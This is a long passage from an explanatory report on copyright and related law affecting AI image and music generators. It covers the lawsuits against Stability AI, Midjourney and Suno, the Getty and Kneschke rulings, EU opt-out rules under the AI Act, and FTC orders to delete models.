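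Ren and colleagues recognise that their result can also be used against artists, and they think future rules may have to deal directly with attribution, consent and fair use. A user with saved copies of Aske's paintings could train much the same adapter as the licensed one. If the service accepted uploads, it would need proof of permission from the uploader, because the file would contain none.

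## Three lawsuits over artists' names, model weights and filters

Artists and studios that could not get an agreement with AI companies have gone to court. In San Francisco, a group of artists is suing Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies over the use of their pictures and names. In London, the photo agency Getty Images argues that Stable Diffusion is itself an illegal copy. In Los Angeles, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are asking a judge to order Midjourney to block their characters. All three disputes were still open in early December 2026. The studios have the best chance of forcing a change in what a generator produces.

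### Artists' names in Andersen v. Stability AI

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. They claimed the companies had infringed their copyrights by training on their work and generating pictures from it. They also claimed the companies had violated their right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names.

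Most of the artists' claims failed at first. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim against Midjourney and DeviantArt, along with the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz, who had not registered their copyrights. He let Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by training on her work. He dismissed the publicity claims because the artists had not shown that the companies used their names to advertise anything, but he allowed the artists to revise and refile them.

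The artists filed again with more plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion. They replaced the publicity claims with two claims against Midjourney alone under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. One is false endorsement, which means leading people to think an artist approves of a product. The other concerns trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise a product's source, such as the shape of a bottle.

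Both claims rest partly on a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles Midjourney could supposedly imitate. Its chief executive, David Holz, had shared the list on the chat service Discord. The first complaint had lacked such an example of the company itself using artists' names to show what its product could do.

In August 2024 Orrick let both claims proceed, along with copyright claims against all four companies. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* quotes him as saying the artists "have no protection over 'simple, cartoony drawings' or 'gritty fantasy paintings.'" But he thought a court should consider all the elements of each artist's look together, and also Midjourney's use of the artists' names and of CLIP, which connects those names with pictures.

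The trade dress claim comes closer to protecting a style than anything else in these lawsuits. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed by both sides, the artists ask whether Midjourney misappropriated their trade dress "by generating images imitating their distinctive artistic styles". The filing lists eight plaintiffs, including Rutkowski but no longer McKernan.

That claim will be hard to win because an artist has to prove that buyers associate the look with one source. People who saw an unsigned picture of a harbour in thick gouache with one orange light would have to think of Jorun Aske. Frochte's measurements suggest that many artists would struggle to prove this, since the usual style score often can't separate a painter from a close rival. The artists have at least one helpful precedent, *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha International* (1992), in which a federal court in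 New York treated the look of Itzchak Tarkay's paintings of women in cafés as trade dress. Other courts have been reluctant to follow it, and in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the Supreme Court warned against using trademark law to extend copyright.

A false endorsement claim does not require the artists to define a style, but they still have to show that people are likely to be confused. Someone who types Rutkowski's name into Midjourney presumably knows that he did not paint the result. Confusion is more likely among people who see the picture later, as happened with the false *New Yorker* signatures.

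In June 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence, held that Midjourney's training data was irrelevant to both Lanham Act claims, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a summary in a legal database. To decide whether Midjourney's pictures imitate an artist's trade dress, a court only has to compare them with the artist's work. An artist could therefore win the trade dress claim without proving that Midjourney trained on any of their paintings, and Midjourney couldn't defend itself by showing that it had removed them from its training data.

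The training data matters a great deal to the copyright claims, but it has been difficult to use. Stability AI gave the artists' lawyers about 100 terabytes of data in more than 260,000 files, without an index. The lawyers complained that the company would not share the guide it uses to navigate them. Stability AI replied that it had handed over the data as it normally stores it. Even after getting the files in a lawsuit, which no artist in Spawning's registry could do, the plaintiffs did not know which pictures had trained which model.

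The case has also been slow. A February order moved the hearing on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits. On 28 September 2026, Orrick postponed it again, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The trial, once planned for April 2027, no longer has a date.

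### Whether a trained model is a copy

The artists' most ambitious copyright theory is that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures, so anyone who distributes the model distributes copies. American law defines a copy broadly, as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Orrick held in 2024 that a model could in principle contain a work as a mathematical representation, but left for later whether Stable Diffusion contains any of the artists' works.

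Emad Mostaque had given the artists some help by saying that Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick thought Mostaque's comments might also show that the company meant to encourage infringement. DeviantArt objected that it had only used Stability AI's model, and that the artists' theory would make countless other users liable too. The objection is serious, because under that theory a hobbyist who downloads the weights would be copying every picture in them. Orrick let the claim continue anyway, because the artists alleged that copies remained in every version, including DeviantArt's.

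Mostaque's claim can't be literally true. The model's two gigabytes, divided among the 600 million training images that Ren and colleagues count for version 1.4, come to about three bytes per image, enough to record the colour of one pixel. But the model does not divide its capacity evenly. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and recovered about a hundred near-copies. A court that took this evidence seriously would have to consider separately whether the model contains a copy of each picture, and for most pictures it would probably find that the model does not.

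Getty tried a different argument against Stability AI in England. It had originally also sued over training and over the generated pictures, but it dropped both claims during the trial. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It dropped the claim about generated pictures partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them, although such a block does little against a determined user.

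Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion required copying its photographs, so the model was an infringing copy even if it contained none of them.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that the model weights were an infringing copy in November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file on a server, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy, or at least have contained one at some point. Training changes the weights so that they hold patterns learned from the photographs, but in her view this did not make them a copy. Similarly, if a painter learns from illegally photocopied catalogues, the photocopies infringe but her later paintings don't.

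Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but under it a company can train a model abroad, where an English court may have no say, and then offer it to British customers. Getty can reasonably argue that the rule on imports exists to stop people from escaping copyright this way.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion carried garbled versions of the watermarks used by Getty and its iStock brand. Smith found infringement in a few examples, which she called "historic and extremely limited in scope". She held Stability AI, rather than the user, responsible for the watermarks because the company controlled the model's training data. This could help artists such as the *New Yorker* cartoonists if they had registered their signatures as trade marks.

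Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy question. The Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The appeal can't settle whether training in Britain would be legal, because Getty dropped that claim. Getty is also suing Stability AI in California.

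A week after the English judgment, a court in Munich reached a very different result, holding that the model behind ChatGPT itself contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities for the memorised lyrics were often close to 100 per cent. If each correct token in a 100-token verse has a probability of 99 per cent, the model will write the whole verse correctly about 37 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, it will practically never do so. OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data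 mining, but the court held that memorising a lyric goes beyond mining. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court extended this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the song generator Suno over six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file. Those formats lose some detail, but a JPEG of a painting is still a copy of it. The comparison counters the objection that weights are only numbers. It works less well for a model as a whole, because a JPEG reliably reproduces one picture, while a model reproduces a small share of its training data and only in response to suitable prompts.

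The Freelance says the Munich court directly contradicted the English one. The two rulings do differ in tone, but the courts also had different evidence. Getty did not argue that its photographs were still in the weights, whereas GEMA produced lyrics and songs that the models had output. If Getty had shown Smith a photograph that the model had reproduced almost intact, she could have called the model a copy of that photograph without changing her test.

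Neither approach would give Aske control over her style. If one of her harbour paintings became a popular poster and appeared 500 times in the training data, while her other paintings appeared once or twice, a model might memorise the poster. Under the Munich ruling, she could object to the model containing that poster, but not to its ability to generate new harbour scenes in the same gouache style.

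### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Their complaints show Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson next to the originals. The studios argue that Midjourney infringed their copyrights both by training on the characters and by supplying pictures of them to subscribers.

The plaintiffs want damages and an order that would stop Midjourney from offering its image and video services without technical measures to protect their characters. They argue that this is possible because Midjourney already restricts violence and nudity, and other image services already have protections for copyrighted works.

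The second point is true, although those protections are incomplete, as ChatGPT's substitutes for Spider-Man showed. Even incomplete protections show that Midjourney could produce fewer infringing pictures at modest cost, which is probably all the studios need to prove.

Midjourney relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on its market. Midjourney argues that training teaches the model general patterns. It has also argued that subscribers have legitimate reasons to generate images of famous characters, such as making fan art, trying out ideas or offering social criticism. A filter that blocks Darth Vader would also block a political cartoon of a senator in Vader's helmet.

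American courts have not settled whether training is fair use. In 2025 two judges in San Francisco found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against fair use in a case brought by the publisher Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). That case concerned a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own, so it is not a close match for an image generator. Even if Midjourney wins on training, it would still have to defend the images it generates, and a nearly exact Bart Simpson is much harder to defend than training.

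Midjourney has also asked the court to remove the claim that it contributed to its subscribers' infringement. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about Cox, an internet provider, that limited this kind of liability. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The motion was still pending at the end of September. If Midjourney wins, the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself makes the pictures, since its servers generate them.

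### What the studios have to disclose

In June 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on what the studios had to give Midjourney. The company had asked for records of the studios' own use of generative AI, hoping to show that they did what they accused it of doing. It had also asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers tried before filing the complaint. The judge ordered the studios to produce records about AI images and videos that were intended for consumers and featured the works in the case. The studios did not have to disclose tools for internal use, or prompts left out of the complaint, because those prompts would reveal how the lawyers had prepared the case.

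The unused prompts could help show how well Midjourney's existing safeguards work. An order for more filters would seem less urgent if the lawyers needed 500 attempts to get one image of Darth Vader than if he appeared on the first attempt. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) that the ruling makes it harder to investigate how well the safeguards work, which seems wrong to her.

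The judge noted that subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts connected with the studios' works, and that the two sides were agreeing on a method for taking a statistical sample. That sample may be better evidence than the results a studio's lawyer gets, because it would show how often ordinary subscribers get a protected character.

Midjourney challenged the limits in July. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company still insists on learning how the studios use AI internally. It argues, for instance, that if a studio trained a private model on unlicensed pictures to draw storyboards, this would be evidence of an industry custom. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called the requests a fishing expedition. The Ukrainian article *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the studios don't want to shut Midjourney down, only to stop it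 from copying their films and shows.

The studios have done better than the artists at getting usable training data. Under an order of 29 September 2026, Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The copy must include captions and other descriptive data. Midjourney must also provide an index and a sworn statement from a named person that nothing is missing. In the artists' case, the magistrate judge limited the copyright evidence from Midjourney to data from LAION because the artists' complaint had mentioned no other source.

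### What each court could order

The table lists the main orders the courts could make if the plaintiffs win. Only the Munich court has made one so far, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that it is not yet enforceable.

| Claim | Possible order | Effect on style |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' copyright claims | Damages; destruction of infringing copies | None directly, since a new model could learn the style from other pictures |
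| Artists' claims over names and trade dress | Damages; limits on Midjourney's use of their names and perhaps on imitations | Some, mostly when a prompt includes a name |
| Getty's appeal | Damages; an end to distributing the affected models in Britain | None directly |
| GEMA against Suno | Damages; an end to storing six songs in the model and to offering that model in Germany | None |
| Studios' claims against Midjourney | Damages; filters for characters | None |

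Damages in the artists' case could be very large. For each work registered in time, an American court can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The artists want to represent a class that they believe has millions of members. Even at the minimum award, damages for a million eligible works would come to $750 million. The defendants deny that the case should be a class action, and without a class the damages would be far smaller.

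Large claims tend to end in settlements, which may leave the models unchanged. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models. A similar settlement with the artists would pay them for past copying without making it harder to imitate them.

The artists have asked for the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of all infringing copies. That request plainly covers stored pictures. It would also cover the weights if they count as copies, and perhaps even if they don't, because the statute also mentions articles used to make copies. A judge has discretion and might prefer to let a company erase particular works from a model, though the methods are imperfect. No order could reach the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on users' computers.

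The Suno order is the clearest example so far of a duty about what a model contains. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, it requires Suno to stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model", with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter on finished songs could satisfy the part of the order about outputs, but the six works would still be in the weights. To comply with the rest, Suno would have to remove them, retrain the model or stop offering it in Germany. It is unclear how GEMA would check a removal, since even if one prompt fails to produce a song, another might succeed.

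In the published translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026) also forbids Suno to reproduce or publicly perform altered versions of the songs without GEMA's consent. This makes it harder for Suno to avoid the order by changing a few notes, but an altered version is covered only if it derives from one of the six songs.

If Getty wins its appeal, the consequences could be broader than those of the Munich ruling, because Getty wouldn't have to recover any photographs from the weights. Any model trained abroad on protected pictures might then be an infringing copy in Britain. Developers would have a strong reason to license their training data or leave the British market. Photographers would gain bargaining power over the use of their photographs, though a licensed model could still learn a photographer's style from other people's work.

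A filter is close to what the studios want. A developer can add one without retraining the model, and OpenAI already checks finished pictures for other purposes. European law may give developers another reason to check what their systems produce. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court.

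### Why characters are easier to protect

American copyright protects a character separately from the pictures in which it appears. Federal courts in California require the character to have physical and conceptual qualities, to be recognisable wherever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. Darth Vader easily meets this test. If Midjourney draws him in a new scene, Disney does not have to find a film still with the same pose, because the mask, cape and armour are enough.

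An illustrator's style has no such protection. Rutkowski would have to show that the new picture copied protected parts of a particular painting of his. A picture of a dragon in golden light that matches none of his compositions would probably be lawful, even if it reminded every viewer of him.

Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt made much the same argument in October 2026, when they asked a court to dismiss EVOX Productions' lawsuit over about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports their claim that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look". If the court accepts this argument, EVOX will have failed despite its huge catalogue of nearly uniform pictures, although the owner of a single well-drawn character might have succeeded.

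Characters also make simpler evidence than styles. The studios can search Midjourney's prompts for "Darth Vader", count the matches and show a jury the results. A filter can compare a finished picture with reference images of Vader, and most people would agree when it had made a mistake. Aske's lawyer and Midjourney's could look at the same picture of a harbour and honestly disagree about whether it was in her style.

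The studios can also show a licensing market that Midjourney may be damaging. Companies pay to put Disney's characters on lunchboxes and in games, and OpenAI had agreed to license some for Sora before that deal collapsed. Unlicensed pictures compete with those licences. An illustrator who loses commissions to imitations may lose a larger share of her income, but a court won't count a lost fee for using her style unless the law gives her a right to charge one.

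Some artists have recurring characters as well as a style. Andersen draws a version of herself throughout her webcomic, so she may be able to object to new pictures of that character, which Rutkowski can't do for his unnamed knights and dragons. Aske could gain similar protection by putting the same distinctive lighthouse keeper in all her harbour scenes, but it would cover only the keeper, and a user could still ask for the harbour without him.

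## The European opt-out rule and orders to delete models

In the European Union, a company may copy Jorun Aske's paintings to train an image generator unless she has reserved her rights in a form that software can read. This rule comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and the AI Act now requires developers to have a policy for obeying it. Neither law protects her style. Privacy regulators in America and Europe have claimed the power to make a company delete a trained model, but none appears to have used it on an artist's behalf.

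### What Article 4 allows

The directive covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for this purpose, and authors can't opt out. Article 4 extends this permission to everyone else, including companies that want to sell the result. They must have lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Article 4 gives authors no right to payment.

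An author can withdraw a work from Article 4 by expressly reserving its use "in an appropriate manner". For online works, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example, while German law requires them. Developers then need the author's permission to mine the work, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

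The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether training a generator counts as mining. On 3 November 2026 its adviser Maciej Szpunar wrote that it usually does, in the same opinion that discussed Google's liability for Gemini's answers. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, in his view, developers must respect reservations and may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protection. But Szpunar thought the questions about training were inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. He answered them only for completeness, so the court could decide the case without settling whether training counts as mining.

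### One portfolio under the rule

Suppose Aske has 60 paintings on her own website. A picture agency offers 20 of them, a gallery shows 10, and fans have reposted a few.

On her own site, Aske has to write the reservation, usually in robots.txt. Until now she has had to list each company's crawler separately. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft said they would accept a single shared entry. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that Aske would add a group called `__usage_ai-training` and disallow the whole site beneath it. An existing rule for all crawlers doesn't count as the shared entry. None of the companies had begun to honour it by 1 November, so she still needs the separate entries too. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to implement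 it "in the coming months".

Aske can't edit the agency's site, so the agency has to post a reservation there. A German appeal court has held that an agency's reservation also counts as the photographer's. The gallery may not be acting as her agent, and she would have to ask it to add a reservation. She can do very little about the fans' pages. The directive refers to reserving the use of a work, so she could argue that the reservation on her own site covers every copy of the painting. But there is no reservation on a fan's page for a crawler to detect, and no court has said how far a developer must look for one.

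The developer then has to read these signals before it copies anything, leave out the paintings Aske has reserved, and ask for a licence if it still wants to use them. The same duty applies to a hobbyist in the EU who downloads twenty paintings to train a LoRA adapter, though Aske is unlikely to find out about the download.

Article 3 lets a research organisation ignore an artist's reservation of rights when it compiles a training list. LAION publishes only links, so a company that trains on LAION's list has to download the pictures itself. Article 3 does not cover the company's copies, so the company has to check for reservations again. If it downloaded the artist's paintings before she reserved her rights, the copying was probably lawful, and she would have to argue that the company no longer needs to keep the copies.

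### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it from a picture agency's website in the second half of 2021, while assembling LAION-5B. Software compared the image with its description, and LAION discarded pairs that did not match well enough. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the Federal Court of Justice's press release published by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

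The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception. It held that publishing a free dataset is a non-commercial purpose even if companies later use the dataset to make money (Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The judges also suggested, without deciding, that the agency's terms might be machine-readable because language models can understand ordinary sentences.

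The appeal court dismissed the claim again on 10 December 2025, but disagreed with the lower court about the agency's terms. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), it held that both exceptions protected LAION and that the agency's reservation had not taken the form the law requires. Software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to skip the work automatically, not just load the text. The court judged this by the technology available in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software could have understood the terms then. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* adds that the terms never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that they prohibited it.

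Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) doubts that a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025, when language models could read such terms easily. That seems right, and the developers of those models would struggle to argue that no software can interpret "you may not train AI on these pictures". Szpunar also accepts terms of use if current crawlers can interpret them reliably. But Aske would be unwise to depend on a sentence in her terms. Open Future contrasts a Dutch ruling, which required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process, with a Danish one that accepted a ban on scraping in an ordinary web page.

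The appeal ruling concerns only the copy Kneschke complained about, which LAION made to check a caption. LAION did not train an image generator with that copy, so no German court has decided in this case whether Stability AI was allowed to train on his photograph.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs an exception to justify it. According to an AFP report on the hearing, Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the two sides disputed whether this was mining. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining because it produced the information that the picture and caption matched.

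The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but it may not end the case. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the judges to refer questions about opt-outs and research to the EU's highest court. If they do, they will decide Kneschke's claim only after that court has answered.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 4, artists had to find out for themselves whether a developer had obeyed their opt-outs. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and obey opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Both duties apply even to providers who release their weights for free.

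The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask it to withdraw a model from the European market.

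According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a provider has to respect European reservations wherever in the world it trains, and the AI Office does not have to check the training data work by work. So the Office can ask a company whether it has a sensible policy, but Aske can't expect it to find out what happened to her ferry painting.

She is unlikely to find out from the public summary either. Under the European Commission's template, a provider describes its datasets, names its crawlers and lists the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A portfolio site such as ArtStation would probably make the list, but a personal site with 60 pictures almost certainly would not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightholders who ask about particular domains. Szpunar pointed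 to the summary when he considered how rightholders could check that developers had respected their reservations, which may be a fair answer for a large publisher.

A model that only makes pictures can count as general-purpose. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission presumes that a model qualifies if it can generate text, speech, images or video from a prompt and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably have fallen just short. Its training took 150,000 A100 chip-hours, which would come to 1.7 × 10²³ calculations at the chip's top speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ a second, but training rarely reaches even half that speed. Stability AI's paper on Stable Diffusion 3 gives 5 × 10²² for its largest model. The models that artists fought over and tried to opt out of are therefore probably both below the threshold. The threshold is only a guide, so the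 AI Office could still treat a smaller model as general-purpose. The systems behind ChatGPT's images are presumably far above the threshold.

People who train adapters are exempt in practice, because an hour of training on a gaming graphics card uses far too little computation to make them providers. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

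### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. Those who sign its copyright chapter promise to maintain a copyright policy, collect only content they can lawfully access, use crawlers that follow robots.txt, obey rights reservations, reduce infringing outputs and give rightholders a way to complain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 signatories discussed another commitment with the AI Office, to tell rightholders which crawlers they use and notify them automatically of changes.

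The commitment on outputs requires signatories to put in place proportionate safeguards against reproducing protected training material in a way that infringes copyright. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open models, warn users in the documentation. If a generator returned Aske's ferry painting almost unchanged, she could complain that the safeguards had failed. A new harbour scene in her thick gouache style wouldn't breach the commitment, because it covers only copyright infringement and copyright doesn't protect style.

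OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as did Bria, which makes image generators from licensed pictures. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Stability AI nor Midjourney was on the European Commission's first list of signatories. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 53 of the AI Act and find its own way to show that it does.

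Signatories also promised to obey other reservation methods once the industry and rightholders had agreed on them, and the Commission set out to produce a list. Its consultation closed on 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The Commission held a workshop in June, which ended in disagreement, and postponed the second. De Champris (2026), writing for a technology industry group in *Copyright & AI*, says that none of the seven methods under discussion is fit for purpose. He objects especially to reservations stored inside the image file, because people can alter them and websites routinely strip them.

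The IPTC offers one such method, a metadata field for recording whether others may mine a photograph. This is useful to artists because the reservation stays with the picture when a fan copies it, unless software removes it. De Champris is right that software often does, but his preferred solution, a better robots.txt, does not cover copies on a fan's page.

A registry of fingerprints might catch copies of the ferry picture that Spawning's registry missed because it listed only addresses. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture itself, so a developer could recognise the picture at any address, with or without its metadata. In July 2026 the Commission was finishing a study of whether a European registry of this kind was feasible. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) calls for an EU registry, and says that there is no agreed standard and that developers don't respect existing tools.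 Somebody would still have to decide whether a cropped or recoloured copy counts as the same picture, and who may register it.

### Orders to delete a model

Even a perfect opt-out registry would not change existing models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models in several cases about personal data.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but most users had it on by default and couldn't turn it off. The company also kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them, and it used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face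 data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' photos.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to obtain their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and deletion | Photos, face data and the models built with them |
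| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Photos and any algorithms built with them |

These orders do not depend on whether a model contains the material it learned from, a question that has divided the copyright courts. The FTC could act against Everalbum because the company had wrongly obtained photos and used them in development, so it did not have to extract any faces from the model's weights.

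The checks on compliance were less rigorous. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records and further reports, and a false statement would have exposed the company to serious penalties. But the order did not require an independent expert to search Everalbum's servers or test its later products for traces of the old models. These checks are probably adequate for a company that keeps its models to itself. If Everalbum had published the weights, it could have truthfully sworn that it had deleted its own copy while thousands of other copies remained in use.

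The FTC has imposed these orders on fairly specialised systems, where the disputed data was central to the product. Deleting an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures over one person's complaint would be far more drastic, and a company would have much more reason to fight the order in court.

European regulators can also order developers to delete models, but the rules explicitly require such orders to be proportionate. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published an opinion on AI models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. A regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the model or order the developer to delete part of the training data. If milder measures are not enough, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself.

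Under the opinion, much depends on whether the model is anonymous, meaning that the chances of identifying people from it and of extracting their data by querying it are both insignificant. A generator that draws a recognisable Aske whenever somebody types her name would have trouble meeting that standard. If a developer makes a model anonymous before putting it to use, the earlier breach does not make the model's later operation unlawful. A company that takes over someone else's model should also check how its developer obtained the data. The opinion guides national regulators but issues no orders, and it sets no standard procedure for verifying that a model has been deleted.

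No regulator or court appears to have ordered a company to delete a model because it was trained on an artist's pictures. The Munich order against Suno comes closest, but it concerns six songs, and the company could comply by removing those songs from the model. The FTC's theory might apply if a company had deceived an artist. If a developer promised to exclude registered pictures and then knowingly trained on them, the case would resemble Everalbum's broken promise to its users. Artists would first need evidence of what was in the training set, which they rarely have.

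### Opt-out, opt-in and the British government's retreat

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) makes an economic case for Europe's opt-out. Biga argues that developers can't negotiate a licence for every picture on the web, and that a country requiring them to do so will fall behind in building models suited to its own language and culture. In his view, an opt-out lets training proceed while authors who object keep control of their work. He admits that any rule shifts gains from one side to the other, and that this one works only if authors reserve their rights in a clear, standardised way. Meta funded the research, which is a reason to examine the economic claims closely, but licensing billions of pictures is a real problem.

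Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a model generates, so authors don't depend entirely on controlling the training. This argument is stronger for a film studio, which can protect its characters, than for a painter like Aske. Refusing to supply pictures for training is one of the few ways she can use copyright to bargain.

Creators who want an opt-in start from the ordinary copyright rule that anyone who wants to copy a work must ask first. Under an opt-out, an artist who has never heard of data mining has in effect agreed to it. Artists who do object face the same gaps as those who used Spawning's registry. Another objection is that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission says its registry must not get around that obligation, and describes it as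 an additional way to reserve rights.

Biga's licensing problem is less serious for art than for the web as a whole. Agencies and portfolio sites already represent many artists and could license their work in bulk, as stock photo companies do. Ren and colleagues also found that a generator trained on photographs can learn a painter's style from a small, licensed set of pictures. But photographers would want licences too, and collective deals tend to pay each contributor very little.

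The European Parliament sided largely with creators in March 2026. Its resolution called the existing rules insufficient and asked for more transparency, easier licensing and fair payment. The resolution doesn't change the law, but the Commission is reviewing the directive and consulted on possible reforms in the autumn.

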